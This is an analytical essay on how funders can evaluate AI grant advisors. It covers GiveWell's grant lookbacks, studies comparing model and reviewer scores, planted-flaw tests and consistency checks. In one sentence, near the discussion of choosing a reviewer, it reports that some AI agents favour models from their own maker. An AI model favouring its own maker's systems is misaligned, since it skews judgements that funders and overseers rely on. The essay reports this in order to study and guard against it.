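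The first sign of a problem came from a separate study of water treatment in Kenya, which GiveWell had partly funded. In March 2024, its researchers and Evidence Action compared their data for villages that both had surveyed. The study's data implied that only a third as many people were drinking chlorinated water as Evidence Action's data did. But the two surveys differed in timing and method, and much of the study's data came from the height of the pandemic, which might have explained the gap. Late in 2024, Evidence Action ran two surveys side by side in 69 Kenyan villages. Its own monitors followed their usual procedure, while independent surveyors tried to visit every household. The independent survey implied about 40% fewer users than the monitors' survey.

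In September 2025, GiveWell's *Lookback* on the dispensers lowered the estimated number of users by about 20% overall, on the assumption that Uganda and Malawi had a milder version of Kenya's problem. It put the grant at 5 times the value of giving cash, down from 7. GiveWell called these figures very provisional. By February 2026, independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi had shown that about 2 million people were using the dispensers rather than 5 million, according to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25*. GiveWell decided not to renew its funding in either country. Evidence Action is now closing the programme in Malawi and keeping a little over half of it in Uganda.

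*Following the evidence, even when it's hard*, by the grantee, Evidence Action, explains frankly how its monitoring failed. Local volunteers, who maintain the dispensers and encourage people to use them, listed the households for the survey. The resulting samples tended to miss people who had stopped using chlorine or had never started. The data collectors worked alongside the programme's staff and wanted it to succeed, and they measured chlorine by matching a water sample to a colour wheel, which takes some judgement. Supervisors telephoned 5% to 10% of the surveyed households and checked locations and times. Those checks could confirm that a surveyor had followed the procedure, but could not reveal that the procedure favoured users.

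If an AI grant advisor had opposed this grant in 2022 because it forecast that only a fifth of households would use the chlorine, a review at the end of 2023 would have made the officers' forecast of 55% look almost perfect and the AI's look far too low. Two years later, Evidence Action reported that real use was about a third of what it had measured, which would have shown that the AI was right. A funder that compares advisors using grantees' own reports will tend to reward whichever advisor trusts grantees more.

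### Two harder cases

For most of these grants, GiveWell checked how many people a programme reached and assumed the effect on each person. In Congo, it also tested the effect. Net campaigns reach the country's provinces in different years, so staff could use a national household survey from 2023–24 to compare children born just after a local campaign with children born just before it. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 29* reports that the campaigns cut the risk of death by about a quarter, close to what GiveWell had originally assumed.

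This is good evidence that nets save lives in Congo, but weaker evidence about what GiveWell's money added. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes the grant that followed the review. GiveWell expects about 92 million nets to be distributed and thinks half of them would have reached people without the grant. An error in that share would matter as much as an error in the mortality estimate, and comparing birth dates can't correct it.

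The review helped more with improving the programme than with judging whoever chose it. More than 80% of infants slept under a net soon after a campaign, but only about half did two years later and about a fifth after three. GiveWell is therefore paying for campaigns every 24 months, instead of the usual 30, in up to five provinces with many malaria deaths.

AI also made the review easier. Alex Cohen, whose team leads the lookbacks, said in the GiveWell webinar that staff had long discussed this kind of analysis but lacked the time. Anthropic's Claude Code helped with the statistics, subject to a good deal of checking, and AI tools helped process interviews from five provinces. The interviewers looked for places where campaigns had gone badly, and heard about fraud, favouritism and people using nets to build rafts. If reviews take this much less work, more funders may be able to do them,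 whether or not AI proves to be the better advisor.

The pneumonia grants were harder to assess. Between 2016 and 2022, GiveWell gave about $13 million to Results for Development, which first bought a children's antibiotic, amoxicillin, for Tanzania's public clinics and later advised the government on buying its own. The share of clinics with the medicine in stock rose from 48% in 2017 to 90% in 2022. But the government already wanted to increase the supply, so some of the rise would probably have happened anyway. GiveWell also had no measurement from before the work began, because it thought it unethical to hold back medicine to take one.

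To estimate what would have happened without the grant, GiveWell had surveyors track medicines that the grant did not target. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) on the pneumonia grants gives the share of clinics stocking each medicine. The last column below shows the change in amoxicillin's share minus the change in each other medicine's share.

| Medicine | May 2020 | March 2022 | Change | Implied effect of the grant |
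|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin (targeted) | 80% | 90% | +10 points | |
| Zinc with rehydration salts | 69% | 59% | −10 | +20 points |
| Benzylpenicillin | 84% | 90% | +6 | +4 |
| Iron and folic acid | 76% | 90% | +14 | −4 |
| Paracetamol | 62% | 99% | +37 | −27 |

Depending on the comparison, the grant either raised the availability of amoxicillin by 20 points or lowered it by 27. The second estimate is hardly believable, but the range shows how much the choice of comparison matters. These estimates also exclude the larger rise before 2020, for which there are fewer comparisons. Zinc with rehydration salts is a reasonable comparison because it lost the same outside funding in 2016, but it also gives the most favorable estimate of the grant's effect. GiveWell says that not choosing a comparison in advance was a mistake.

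The more persuasive evidence came from interviews. Tanzania's health ministry used to forecast demand from the amount of amoxicillin that clinics had handed out, so a shortage one year led to a low forecast for the next. Results for Development added population and disease figures to the model, and the forecast rose by 35%. The ministry's chief pharmacist, whom GiveWell interviewed without the grantee present, praised this work. GiveWell in effect did a contribution analysis. It identified a real obstacle and showed that the grantee had helped remove it, but could not say how much medicine that added. Its best guess is that the grants were worth 9 times as much as giving cash, though it sees only a 50% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 13.

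### Reviews after twenty years

GiveWell reviews its grants early because most are meant to work quickly. A funder whose grants take decades to show results may hope that a later review will settle more questions, and the W.K. Kellogg Foundation's Building Bridges Initiative is a useful test of that hope. Between 1997 and 2002, the initiative spent $13.5 million on university centres and other groups that taught people to manage charities, 19 in the United States and eight in Latin America. Better courses were supposed to produce more capable leaders, then stronger local organisations, and then a better quality of life in their communities.

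Weber and Long (2021), in *Assessing Philanthropic Impact*, revisited the American grantees about two decades later. Eleven of the 19 were still running programmes like those Kellogg had supported. Three seemed to have stopped or cut back, and five had closed the funded unit or turned into something else. Weber and Long credit the initiative with helping to establish a new academic field, but call its success in improving community life "doubtful and complex to assess".

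Much of the evidence comes from 12 interviews, which according to the article covered 11 of the 19 American teams. The published list of interviewees names only ten organisations, and one of those, Grand Valley State University, is missing from the article's list of the 19 grantees. The other nine include five programmes that continued and four that closed, shrank or changed, so the interviews did not simply favour the survivors. Enthusiasts may well be over-represented, though, because Weber and Long wrote to everyone whose address they could find and interviewed those who replied. They acknowledge that these people were probably committed to the field.

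The review was also less independent than a reader might assume. Robert Long worked at the Kellogg Foundation until 2008 and wrote the initiative's confidential updates and a progress report to the board. The review uses those documents, which came from his personal papers, as evidence. The centre that publishes the journal had received $900,000 from Kellogg in 1992. These ties don't make the findings wrong, and Long probably understood the programme better than any outsider could. But the article's discussion of bias covers the interviewees' motives and memories and omits Long's.

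Even after twenty years, there was no counterfactual for Kellogg's grants. American universities had 17 programmes in charity management in 1990 and 76 in 1997, the year the initiative began, so the field was already growing fast. To estimate what Kellogg added, one would want to know what happened to similar centres it did not fund. A centre's survival is also a doubtful measure of success, since Yale now runs only a limited programme, yet the researchers who trained there went on to lead the field.

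Research funders have had similar trouble. RAND Europe's *Project Retrosight* (2011) presents case studies of 29 grants for research on heart disease and stroke, made 15 to 20 years earlier in Australia, Canada and Britain. It found no correlation between a project's academic output and its wider benefits, and a minority of the projects produced most of the economic gains. Because so much depends on a few successes, we can learn something from 29 grants about how research produces benefits, but very little about whether the people who chose them chose well. The study also covered only funded projects.

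### What hindsight distorts

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. After the dispenser surveys, it seems obvious that villagers would not add chlorine to every container of water for years. But New Incentives also depends on repeated effort, since parents must bring a child back to the clinic several times, and about 89% of the children it enrolled stayed in the programme. A reviewer who blames the officers for ignoring "behaviour change" should check whether the same warning would have stopped the vaccination grant. New Incentives pays parents, so a careful officer might have told the two cases apart, but that argument would be much more convincing if someone had made it in 2022.

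A related mistake is to judge a decision by its result. GiveWell still thinks the dispenser grant was the right decision given what it knew in 2022, although it wishes it had paid for independent checks sooner. In the 2025 review it also said that, given what it knew by then, it probably would not have made the grant at full size. This was mainly because GiveWell had less money than expected relative to its opportunities, so it had raised its standard for all grants. The two judgements are compatible, and only the first is about the quality of the officers' advice.

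Memory is a particular problem when a review comes long after the grant. Someone interviewed in 2020 about a grant from 1997 has had 23 years to turn events into a story, and people whose careers began with the grant are likely to remember it fondly. A shorter delay only reduces the problem. Cohen remembers the original debate about New Incentives, when the estimate was close to the level GiveWell required, so even a separate review team is partly reviewing its colleagues and its own past.

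That debate also shows how selective labels affect reviews. If the estimate had been slightly lower, GiveWell might have turned New Incentives down, and nobody would have written a lookback showing that the programme was twice as good as estimated. Such mistakes don't appear in reviews, so an over-cautious advisor looks better than it should.

Selection affects the funded grants too. Suppose a hundred projects are each worth 8 times as much as giving cash, and an advisor overestimates half of them by 4 and underestimates the other half by 4. The advisor has no bias on average. A funder that requires a rating of at least 10 will fund the fifty projects rated at 12 and later find that each is worth 8. The reviews will make the advisor look far too optimistic, because the funder rejected all fifty projects that the advisor underestimated. The effect is larger when the funder is more selective,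 so comparing how far grants fell short of two advisors' estimates is misleading if the advisors worked to different standards.

### Judging an officer, and what to write down now

A good review can show which of an officer's assumptions were wrong, by how much, and whether the officer could have known better. Adam Salisbury, who led several of GiveWell's reviews, separates shocks that nobody could reasonably have foreseen from those that somebody should have. Covid-19 delayed the work in Tanzania, and Salisbury doesn't blame the original forecast for that. A presidential election delayed a malaria vaccine grant in Kenya, but election dates are public in advance. An AI grant advisor that lists the election as a risk has shown better judgement on that point than an officer who doesn't, even if the grant succeeds.

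Ranking two advisors by what their grants achieved would take far more grants than the small number GiveWell has reviewed. Suppose the value per pound of an advisor's grants typically varies by a factor of two around the advisor's average. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one advisor's grants are 20% better, a funder would need accurate measurements of about 230 grants from each. GiveWell also chose the first two grants it reviewed partly because they were large or important to its work, which is sensible for learning about programmes but does not produce a fair sample of an advisor's decisions.

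Funders can make later reviews much more informative by keeping better records at the start. For each application that both advisors assess, a funder should keep:

- the file as it stood on the day of the decision, including notes of telephone calls, and for the AI the model's version, its instructions and any web pages it used;
- each advisor's recommendation, with the amount and conditions, written before either has seen the other's;
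- a prediction for each important step, with a date and a named source of data;
- what each advisor expects to happen without the grant, and which other funders, districts or products would make a fair comparison;
- the risks that each advisor considered;
- the applications it turned down, with the applicants' permission to contact them later.

The predictions need to cover what determines whether the grant works. GiveWell recorded 21 forecasts about New Incentives but says it made no explicit predictions about how many children the charity would enrol or how fast it would expand. For the chlorine dispensers, a useful prediction in 2022 would have been "55% of households with access will have chlorine in their drinking water in 2023, as measured by surveyors who are independent of the grantee and choose from a full list of households". An AI advisor could have recorded its own estimate, such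 as 20%, and both could have been scored later.

The funder also has to arrange the measurement before the grant begins. GiveWell has included external surveys in all its recent safe water grants. Small funders can't do that for every grant, and a foundation with one evaluator for 16 program staff has to choose carefully which grants to evaluate. If it wants to compare advisors, it should start with the applications they disagreed on. Half of the evidence will then come from applicants the funder rejected, and it can follow up with them only if it kept in touch.

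Someone other than the officer who recommended a grant should review it. The reviewer should work from the original file and, where possible, judge the reasoning before learning the result. If an AI does the reviewing, the funder should not rely only on a model from the same company as the advisor, because Betley and colleagues found that some AI agents are biased towards their own maker's models.

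## Studies of agreement between AI and human reviewers

GiveWell's lookbacks took years and covered only grants that GiveWell had made. An agreement study is much quicker and can include rejected applications. Researchers have an AI rank applications that people have already scored, then compare the two rankings. They usually measure agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

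In the main studies, the human reviewers are researchers who read a proposal and score it. A program officer who also investigates the applicant would probably be harder for an AI to match, but these studies don't test that.

### The British applications

Thelwall and colleagues obtained 2,267 applications to four open calls from 2023, two from the EPSRC and two from the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC). Outside reviewers had scored each application from 1 to 6. The councils dropped those with low average scores, and funding panel members then scored the rest from 0 to 10 before meeting to discuss them.

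The applications were confidential, so the team had to work in a secure computing environment with no internet access, which ruled out the leading commercial models. It used six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the largest with 32 billion parameters. For the four versions of Google's Gemma 3, the team wrote one short and one long set of instructions based on the councils' published criteria, and worded the request five ways for each. It then averaged the ten scores. Averaging helps because a model's score varies from run to run. If a model gives an application 4 four times and 5 once, the average of 4.2 suggests that the application is slightly better than one that gets 4 every time.

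The models' scores were a poor guide. In the first EPSRC call, reviewers' scores averaged 4.4 with a standard deviation of 0.8, while those from Gemma 3 27B, the largest Gemma, averaged 4.7 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A funder that applied its usual cut-off to such scores would accept nearly every proposal. The models' rankings were more useful, and Gemma 3 27B's were the closest to the reviewers'.

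| Rank correlation, averaged over the four calls | Outside reviewers | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the average human score | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Model with one person | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| One person with another | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The model's correlation of 0.26 with the average of several reviewers is not directly comparable to the 0.24 between individual reviewers. An average is less noisy than a single reviewer, so anyone's ranking will match it better. Given how much the reviewers agreed, one reviewer would correlate about 0.34 with the average of three others. The model's 0.26 is lower than that, and its 0.19 correlation with individual reviewers is lower than their 0.24 with each other.

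Thelwall and colleagues also report that someone who followed Gemma 3 27B when choosing between two applications would pick the one with the higher average reviewer score 57% to 61% of the time, depending on the funding call. Tossing a coin would do so 50% of the time.

The panel figures look much worse for the model, but the comparison was unfair. Panel members had read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so part of their agreement comes from having read the same opinions. The model received no reviews and only two sections of each application, on the project's vision and approach, although its instructions also asked it to consider the team, the budget and ethics. A fairer test of the panel stage would give the model everything the panel had.

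The models are also far less capable than the strongest ones of late 2026, so the study is weak evidence about what AI can do. It is still good evidence about what a funder can get from running a modest model on its own machines.

### Allowing for noisy reviewers

A correlation of 0.24 between reviewers is normal. Thelwall and colleagues cite an analysis of 4,000 social science proposals that found 0.2, and Sandström and Thelwall put the usual range at 0.2 to 0.4. Reviewers working from the same guidelines still weigh originality, feasibility and the applicant's record differently. They also tend to be harsher on subjects they know well, so a proposal that no specialist reviews has an advantage.

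No advisor can predict the part of a reviewer's score that depends on who happened to do the review. The model's 0.19 therefore understates how well it tracks the opinion that reviewers share. Suppose a council could ask hundreds of reviewers about every application and average their scores. Call the result the ideal consensus. If reviewers judge independently, the correlation between two of them is the square of one reviewer's correlation with the consensus. The model's correlation with one reviewer is its own correlation with the consensus multiplied by the reviewer's. So:

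one reviewer with the consensus = √0.24 ≈ 0.49

model with the consensus = 0.19 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 0.39

The unrounded figures give 0.38 for the model. The same calculation for each call changes the picture slightly.

| Call | Model with one reviewer | Two reviewers | One reviewer with the consensus | Model with the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| EPSRC 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
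| ESRC 1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| ESRC 2 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.37 |

Before the correction, the model seems to do better on engineering than on social science. After the correction, its results are about the same across the four calls, which suggests that the difference came from the reviewers. Social science reviewers agreed less with one another, so they were harder to predict. In the first ESRC call, the model was almost as close to the consensus as a single reviewer was.

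Thelwall and colleagues suggest that a model might replace one reviewer, and the correction gives a rough estimate of how this would affect agreement with the consensus. The average of three reviewers would correlate about 0.70 with the consensus, and the average of two about 0.62. Adding the model's score to the two reviewers' scores, where it should count about two-thirds as much as a reviewer's, would raise the correlation to 0.67, recovering more than half of the loss.

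These figures assume that reviewers come from one pool, are about equally reliable and don't influence each other, and that rank correlations behave like ordinary ones. The panel members clearly violate the assumption about influence. Applying the formula to them would give 0.62 for a panel member and 0.23 for the model, but much of the "consensus" would reflect the reviewers' scores that the panel had just read.

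A more basic limit is that the consensus is only what reviewers think on average. If nearly all of them overrate famous laboratories or fashionable methods, averaging more reviewers will reduce their individual errors but not the bias they share.

### A Swedish competition from 1994

Sandström and Thelwall ran a smaller test on 142 applications for medical research fellowships, which they could obtain because Swedish law makes them public. Panels had scored each applicant's research question, methods and competence from 0 to 4. The researchers scanned the old printouts, used Gemma 3 27B to translate the Swedish ones and checked the translations by hand. They then had several open-weight models score every proposal five times.

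Gemma 3 27B again came closest to the experts. Its correlation with their average score was 0.24 when it read the full proposals, the same as in Britain with five scores per application, and 0.33 when it read only titles and summaries. The sample is too small to show that summaries work better, but the full text gave no large advantage. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the model was guessing from patterns and not meaningfully evaluating the proposals. That seems right, since a reviewer checking whether the methods would work should benefit from reading about them.

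Two panels had scored the same proposal in 26 cases, and their scores correlated at 0.62. With so few cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.81. The 0.62 is higher than the British figure partly because a panel's score varies less than a single reviewer's, and perhaps because Swedish medicine was a small field in which panel members knew things about applicants that weren't in the proposals.

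The models agreed with each other more than with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.34 against 0.22. Correcting the 0.22 for noise in the panels' judgments raises it to 0.28. Two models that each correlated 0.28 with the panels' consensus, and shared nothing else, would correlate only about 0.08 with each other, or about 0.15 if the panels were as unreliable as the data allow. So the models' judgments have something in common that the panels' judgments lack. It may come from shared quirks of training, or it may reflect something about the proposals that the panels missed. In either case, a second model is a poor substitute for a second person, because the two models will often make the same mistakes.

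### What stronger models have done

Stronger models have produced mixed results. The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to evaluate research in economics and policy, ran a pilot in which GPT-5.2 Pro rated 55 papers. *Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation* reports that the model's ratings correlated with the experts' at roughly 0.4 to 0.6, depending on what they were rating. The model could be far off on a single paper. It placed a study of forest regeneration at the 87th percentile, while the experts placed it at the 50th, and it had apparently missed what the experts saw as a very important flaw in the timing of the data. These results are preliminary, and a finished paper is easier to judge than a plan because it already contains the evidence.

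*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested frontier models on a task closer to a grant decision, choosing between two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, starting from questions that might have motivated real proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field then scored them from 1 to 5, and four researchers scored each group of three proposals. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

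Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore built the test from clearer cases. They kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time on the 92 remaining pairs.

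Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, agreed with the chosen answer on 60% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. None of the other models, including some that lead on other kinds of tests, did clearly better than chance.

Some of the models' failure came from applying the wrong standard quite consistently, rather than from having no judgement about research. The researchers and the models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models did so anyway. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall 60%, Fable 5 got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, far fewer than it would have by guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

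Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, though the order should not matter.

*TASTE* did not test the researchers or the models at their best. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that the models could not search the web. The timetable supports the calculation, since researchers had 90 minutes to read and 60 minutes to discuss each set of 15 proposals. A program officer would spend far longer on a real grant, and an AI grant advisor would normally have access to more than the proposal.

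The gap between 60% and 77% applies only to pairs on which at least one researcher had a firm view. Applications that divide a real funder's advisors are probably more like the unfiltered pairs, on which the researchers could barely predict each other's judgments.

### Why agreement can't show that the AI is better

An agreement study shows roughly how many applications AI and human reviewers disagree on, but it can't show who is right about any of them. Comparing an AI with a funder's own past decisions, as Stanford Impact Labs has done, has the same limit.

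The Swedish applications were already well known because Wennerås and Wold used them in 1997 to show that women had to be substantially more productive than men to receive comparable scores from the panels. A model that treated the women fairly would have agreed with the panels less than one that copied their bias, and so would have looked worse. Sandström and Thelwall removed applicants' personal details before the models read the proposals, so some of the disagreement they measured may reflect less bias in the models' scores.

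On the British figures, an agreement study could make a perfect advisor look like an ordinary reviewer. Nobody knows how closely the reviewers' consensus follows the true merit of applications, but suppose the correlation is 0.5. An advisor that ranked every application exactly by merit would then correlate 0.5 with the consensus. A single reviewer correlates 0.49 with the consensus, so the advisor would correlate 0.5 × 0.49, or about 0.25, with a single reviewer. That is about the same as the 0.24 correlation between reviewers. If the consensus correlated 0.39 with merit, the perfect advisor would score 0.19, the same as Gemma 3 27B.

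Gemma 3 27B is surely not a perfect judge, and the Swedish results on summaries are a good reason to think it was guessing. But the correlation alone can't show this, because it is equally consistent with a perfect judge and a mediocre imitator of human reviewers.

Thelwall and colleagues accept that it is impossible to know how good reviewers are at picking the best proposals. They argue that experts should still have priority because they have real specialist knowledge, while language models are "clever pattern matchers". They may well be right, but this is an argument for choosing reviewers' scores as the standard. A low correlation between the models' scores and the reviewers' scores does not strengthen it.

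Baig and colleagues analysed recorded discussions between researchers to find out why they disagreed. Some disagreements came from mistakes that a careful AI reviewer might avoid. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct these mistakes if the other researcher notices them. If both missed the earlier work, the mistake stays in the final scores, and a model that takes that work into account is marked down for disagreeing with those scores.

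Another 23% of the disagreements were about facts nobody yet knew, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. A further 21% were about how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success, and a model can differ from the researchers on those weights without being wrong.

A model could be poor at predicting what researchers prefer but good at predicting what will work. Funders presumably care more about what will work, but an agreement study measures only how well the model matches researchers' preferences.

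### Agreement as a test for bad advisors

If any disagreement with human reviewers can be taken to mean that the AI is right, bad advisors can be defended in the same way as good ones. A defender of agreement studies can fairly reply that a funder needs some way to catch an incompetent AI, and that comparing its judgments with those of human reviewers is the cheapest check available.

Comparing an AI's rankings with those of human reviewers can help identify serious failures. Reviewers may be poor judges of which good proposal is best, but they can presumably recognise a hopeless one. An AI has probably failed if it can't distinguish applications that every reviewer placed near the top from those that every reviewer placed near the bottom. The comparison is much less useful for applications in the middle, where the reviewers' own order is mostly noise.

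Another check, which doesn't rely on human judgement, is whether an AI gives the same answer when the options are reordered. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes 80 comparisons, drawn from 19 machine learning papers, in which models chose between directions for further work. Its analysis allows for the order of the options and does not treat the authors' own choices as correct. It separates a model's disagreements with the authors into stable and unstable ones. This distinction is useful to a funder because an AI that changes its answer when two applications swap places has given no real advice about that pair. If it keeps the same answer and gives a reason, an officer should at least read the reason.

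### Agreement as a basis for triage

Funders under pressure mostly want AI for triage, and the case for measuring agreement with human reviewers is stronger there. A funder that only wants to save its reviewers some work can use an AI that is no better than they are, as long as it seldom rejects proposals they would have funded.

A funder that rejected the lowest-ranked applications without any further check could lose some of the best tenth, as judged by the ideal consensus. The table gives rough estimates of how much it would lose, based on the corrected British figures and the assumption that scores follow a bell curve.

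| Applications rejected | At random | By the model | By one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 17% | 17% | 4% | 2% |
| Lowest half | 50% | 24% | 17% |

A correlation that is high enough for screening out a small share of applications can be much too low for screening out a large share. La Caixa's system flagged about 17% of applications in the round described earlier. At that rate, even a model as weak as Gemma 3 27B would lose only about one in 25 of the best applications, and human readers could rescue some of those. At the rate CRANE chose, which was to reject half of the proposals, the same model would lose nearly one in four. CRANE may have used a better model, but a single human reviewer would also have lost about one in six.

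The table shows only how many good applications the funder would lose, but it also matters which ones. One reviewer's odd preferences affect a handful of applications, and other reviewers have different preferences, whereas a model applies the same preferences to every application in every round. Thelwall and colleagues worry that models will be slower than experts to recognize the value of research on something new, such as an emerging virus, and that a field might suffer if models chose its projects for years. A model with a correlation of 0.38 could be fairly good in general but very poor at judging research on new subjects.

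The same concern applies to tie-breaking. Sandström and Thelwall suggest letting a model decide between applications with nearly equal scores, and Thelwall and colleagues say it could possibly replace the lotteries some funders use. If the model agrees with the reviewers' consensus at all, it should do slightly better than a lottery by their standards. But a lottery gives every tied applicant the same chance each time, while a model might reject the same kind of applicant every year.

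The project aims listed in the University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?* include simulating review with AI scores added and studying the effects on equality and diversity.

A funder that already uses AI triage can check the AI's rejections more directly by sending a random sample of them to full review, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If the AI rejects 300 applications and reviewers would have funded 5% of them, a sample of 60 will contain three on average, and there is about a 95% chance that it contains at least one. The funder would also learn what kind of application the AI tends to miss. The check still relies on reviewers to recognise a good application, so it would miss a project that both they and the AI undervalue.

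## Tests that alter an application and watch the AI's score

Agreement studies rely on human scores, which may be wrong. Altering an application avoids this problem because the tester only has to know how the change should affect the score, which is much easier than knowing what the score should be. If the tester removes the only statistician from a team, or triples the travel budget without explanation, a competent advisor should score the application lower than before. If the tester changes only the font, the score should stay the same.

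A useful test includes both irrelevant changes and changes that damage the application. An advisor that gives every application 4 out of 6 would pass every check that uses irrelevant changes, and one with erratic scores would mark down some of the damaged applications by luck.

### Flaws planted in six proposals

Thorne, James and Wang (2026) ran this kind of test on six proposals to the EPSRC, all from one institution, making 42 alterations of six kinds. One altered budget cut staff time from 40% of a full-time post to 1% but left staff costs unchanged. Other alterations shortened the timetable, deleted evidence of the team's skills or replaced exact figures with words like "many" and "several".

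The study compared three ways of getting a review from GPT-OSS, an open-weight model made by OpenAI. In the simplest, the model read the whole proposal once. In another, it reviewed the proposal section by section. In the most elaborate, a "council" of five personas, including a sceptic about methods and an enthusiast for new technology, ranked one another's reviews before a chair wrote the final one. Three other models then judged whether each review had identified the planted flaw. The table gives the share of flaws found, calculated from the study's counts, with half credit for a vague mention.

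| Kind of flaw | Single reading | Section by section | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the funder's call | 36% | 53% | 32% |
| Budget | 27% | 39% | 31% |
| Timetable | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Impact | 5% | 32% | 4% |
| Team's competence | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 3% |

Overall, the reviews missed nearly four in five flaws. The council did no better than a single reading, although it processed about seven times as much text.

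The top row is less impressive than it looks. Thorne and colleagues created those flaws by altering the funder's call rather than the application, and they suspect that the model was trained on many such calls and detected that the altered ones were unusual. Some of the misses in the bottom row may not matter much. The reviews never flagged an undefined acronym, perhaps because the model could infer its meaning, and a busy engineer might also miss one. Failing to flag that a sample size had been removed is more worrying.

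Detection rates are also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who complains about every budget will be right whenever someone has spoiled the budget. The section-by-section reviews found the most flaws, but they also scored proposals about 1.2 points lower on a 1-to-6 scale than the other reviews. A funder repeating the test should count how often the same complaint appears in reviews of the undamaged original.

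Reviewers from the EPSRC's pool judged individual comments on two of the proposals, some written by the AI and some by the original expert reviewers. They found most of the AI's comments valid, but agreed with its criticisms less than with its praise. Criticisms made up 48% of the AI's section-by-section comments, compared with 17% of the experts' comments. The AI also dwelt on compliance issues such as data protection, while experienced reviewers wanted a broader judgement of whether the project deserved public money.

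Scores varied by chance when the model reviewed the same proposal repeatedly. Differences between proposals accounted for only 14% of the variation in scores from a single reading, compared with 50% for section-by-section review. Based on those figures, a funder would have to average about six single readings to get a score as consistent as one section-by-section review. But averaging doesn't correct the score for a flaw that the model misses every time.

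Results from one modest model on six proposals can't show what the best AI of late 2026 can detect. Future tests should also use several versions of each flaw, because *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026) found that a single version can miss weaknesses that other versions expose.

### Applications that differ in one detail

A funder can run a simpler test without technical skill. SMU DataArts' *AI and the Future of Grantmaking* (2026) suggests that before using a tool in a live round, funders give it fictional applications that differ in only one attribute, such as budget size or the organisation's age.

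The funder should decide in advance how each alteration should affect the score, if at all. An organisation's age may be irrelevant to a small arts grant but quite relevant to a five-year contract to run clinics. The funder would also learn almost nothing from a half-point difference in a single pair. If scores vary from run to run as much as Thorne and colleagues' single readings did, the funder would need about 140 pairs, each scored once, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.3 points.

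How the test presents the pair can change the result. In the experiment where models divided $10,000 among people asking for help, Lukk found a gap of $36 between racial groups when the requests differed only in the claimants' names. When the requests also described different situations, which hid the purpose of the test, the gap was $121. The models also favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some groups when ranking requests side by side. So a funder should hide its test cases among ordinary applications and use the same format as a real round.

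Prestige is also worth varying. In *Prestige over merit* (2025), nine models reviewed machine learning papers with altered author details. The models strongly favoured authors at highly ranked institutions, while the effects of gender were smaller and differed between models. Removing names is an easy remedy unless the funder wants the advisor to judge the team.

### Forecasts that must fit together

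An advisor that gives probabilities can be caught contradicting itself, even about events decades away. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) sets out several rules that any sound set of forecasts must obey. For a grant to open a clinic, they might look like this:

P(open by 2028) + P(not open by 2028) = 1

P(open by 2028) ≤ P(open by 2030)

P(success) = P(permit) × P(success if permit) + P(no permit) × P(success if no permit)

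Suppose the advisor gives the clinic a 50% chance of a permit, an 80% chance of success with one and a 20% chance without. The overall chance of success must then be 50%. If the advisor gives 65% when asked directly, at least one of its figures is wrong, and the funder knows this before construction starts. The funder should ask the questions in separate sessions, because a model given them together can make the numbers match.

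*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures how serious such contradictions are, partly by the profit a bettor could make from them. If an advisor gives a 60% chance that the clinic opens and a 55% chance that it doesn't, a bettor could sell it a bet on each outcome for 60p and 55p. Each bet pays £1 if it wins, so the bettor would collect £1.15 and pay out £1 either way.

Funders can add their own rules. For example, a project's estimated chance of reaching its goal should not fall when the grant rises from £100,000 to £150,000, provided that the applicant may leave the extra money unspent. The value per pound may well fall. None of these rules detects forecasts that are consistent but bad. An advisor that gives every project a 50% chance, whatever the permit or the budget, passes all of them.

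### Order, length and layout

Some models are much more sensitive than others to the order of two options. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models on about 541,000 judgements, mostly choices between two answers to a question. Every pair was shown in both orders, so each position should have won half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, while the small model Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 points, so one position won about 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B was also among the most consistent models on repeat runs, so a funder that only checked whether its advisor gave the same answer twice would have rated it highly.

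A model's order bias depends on the task, so a funder can't look it up. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 4 points in that study. But when it compared summaries for *BayesJudge* (2026), its choice changed with the order in 908 cases, and in 794 of those it picked whichever summary came second. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second summary in that paper, but favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026). The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and treat a changed answer as a tie.

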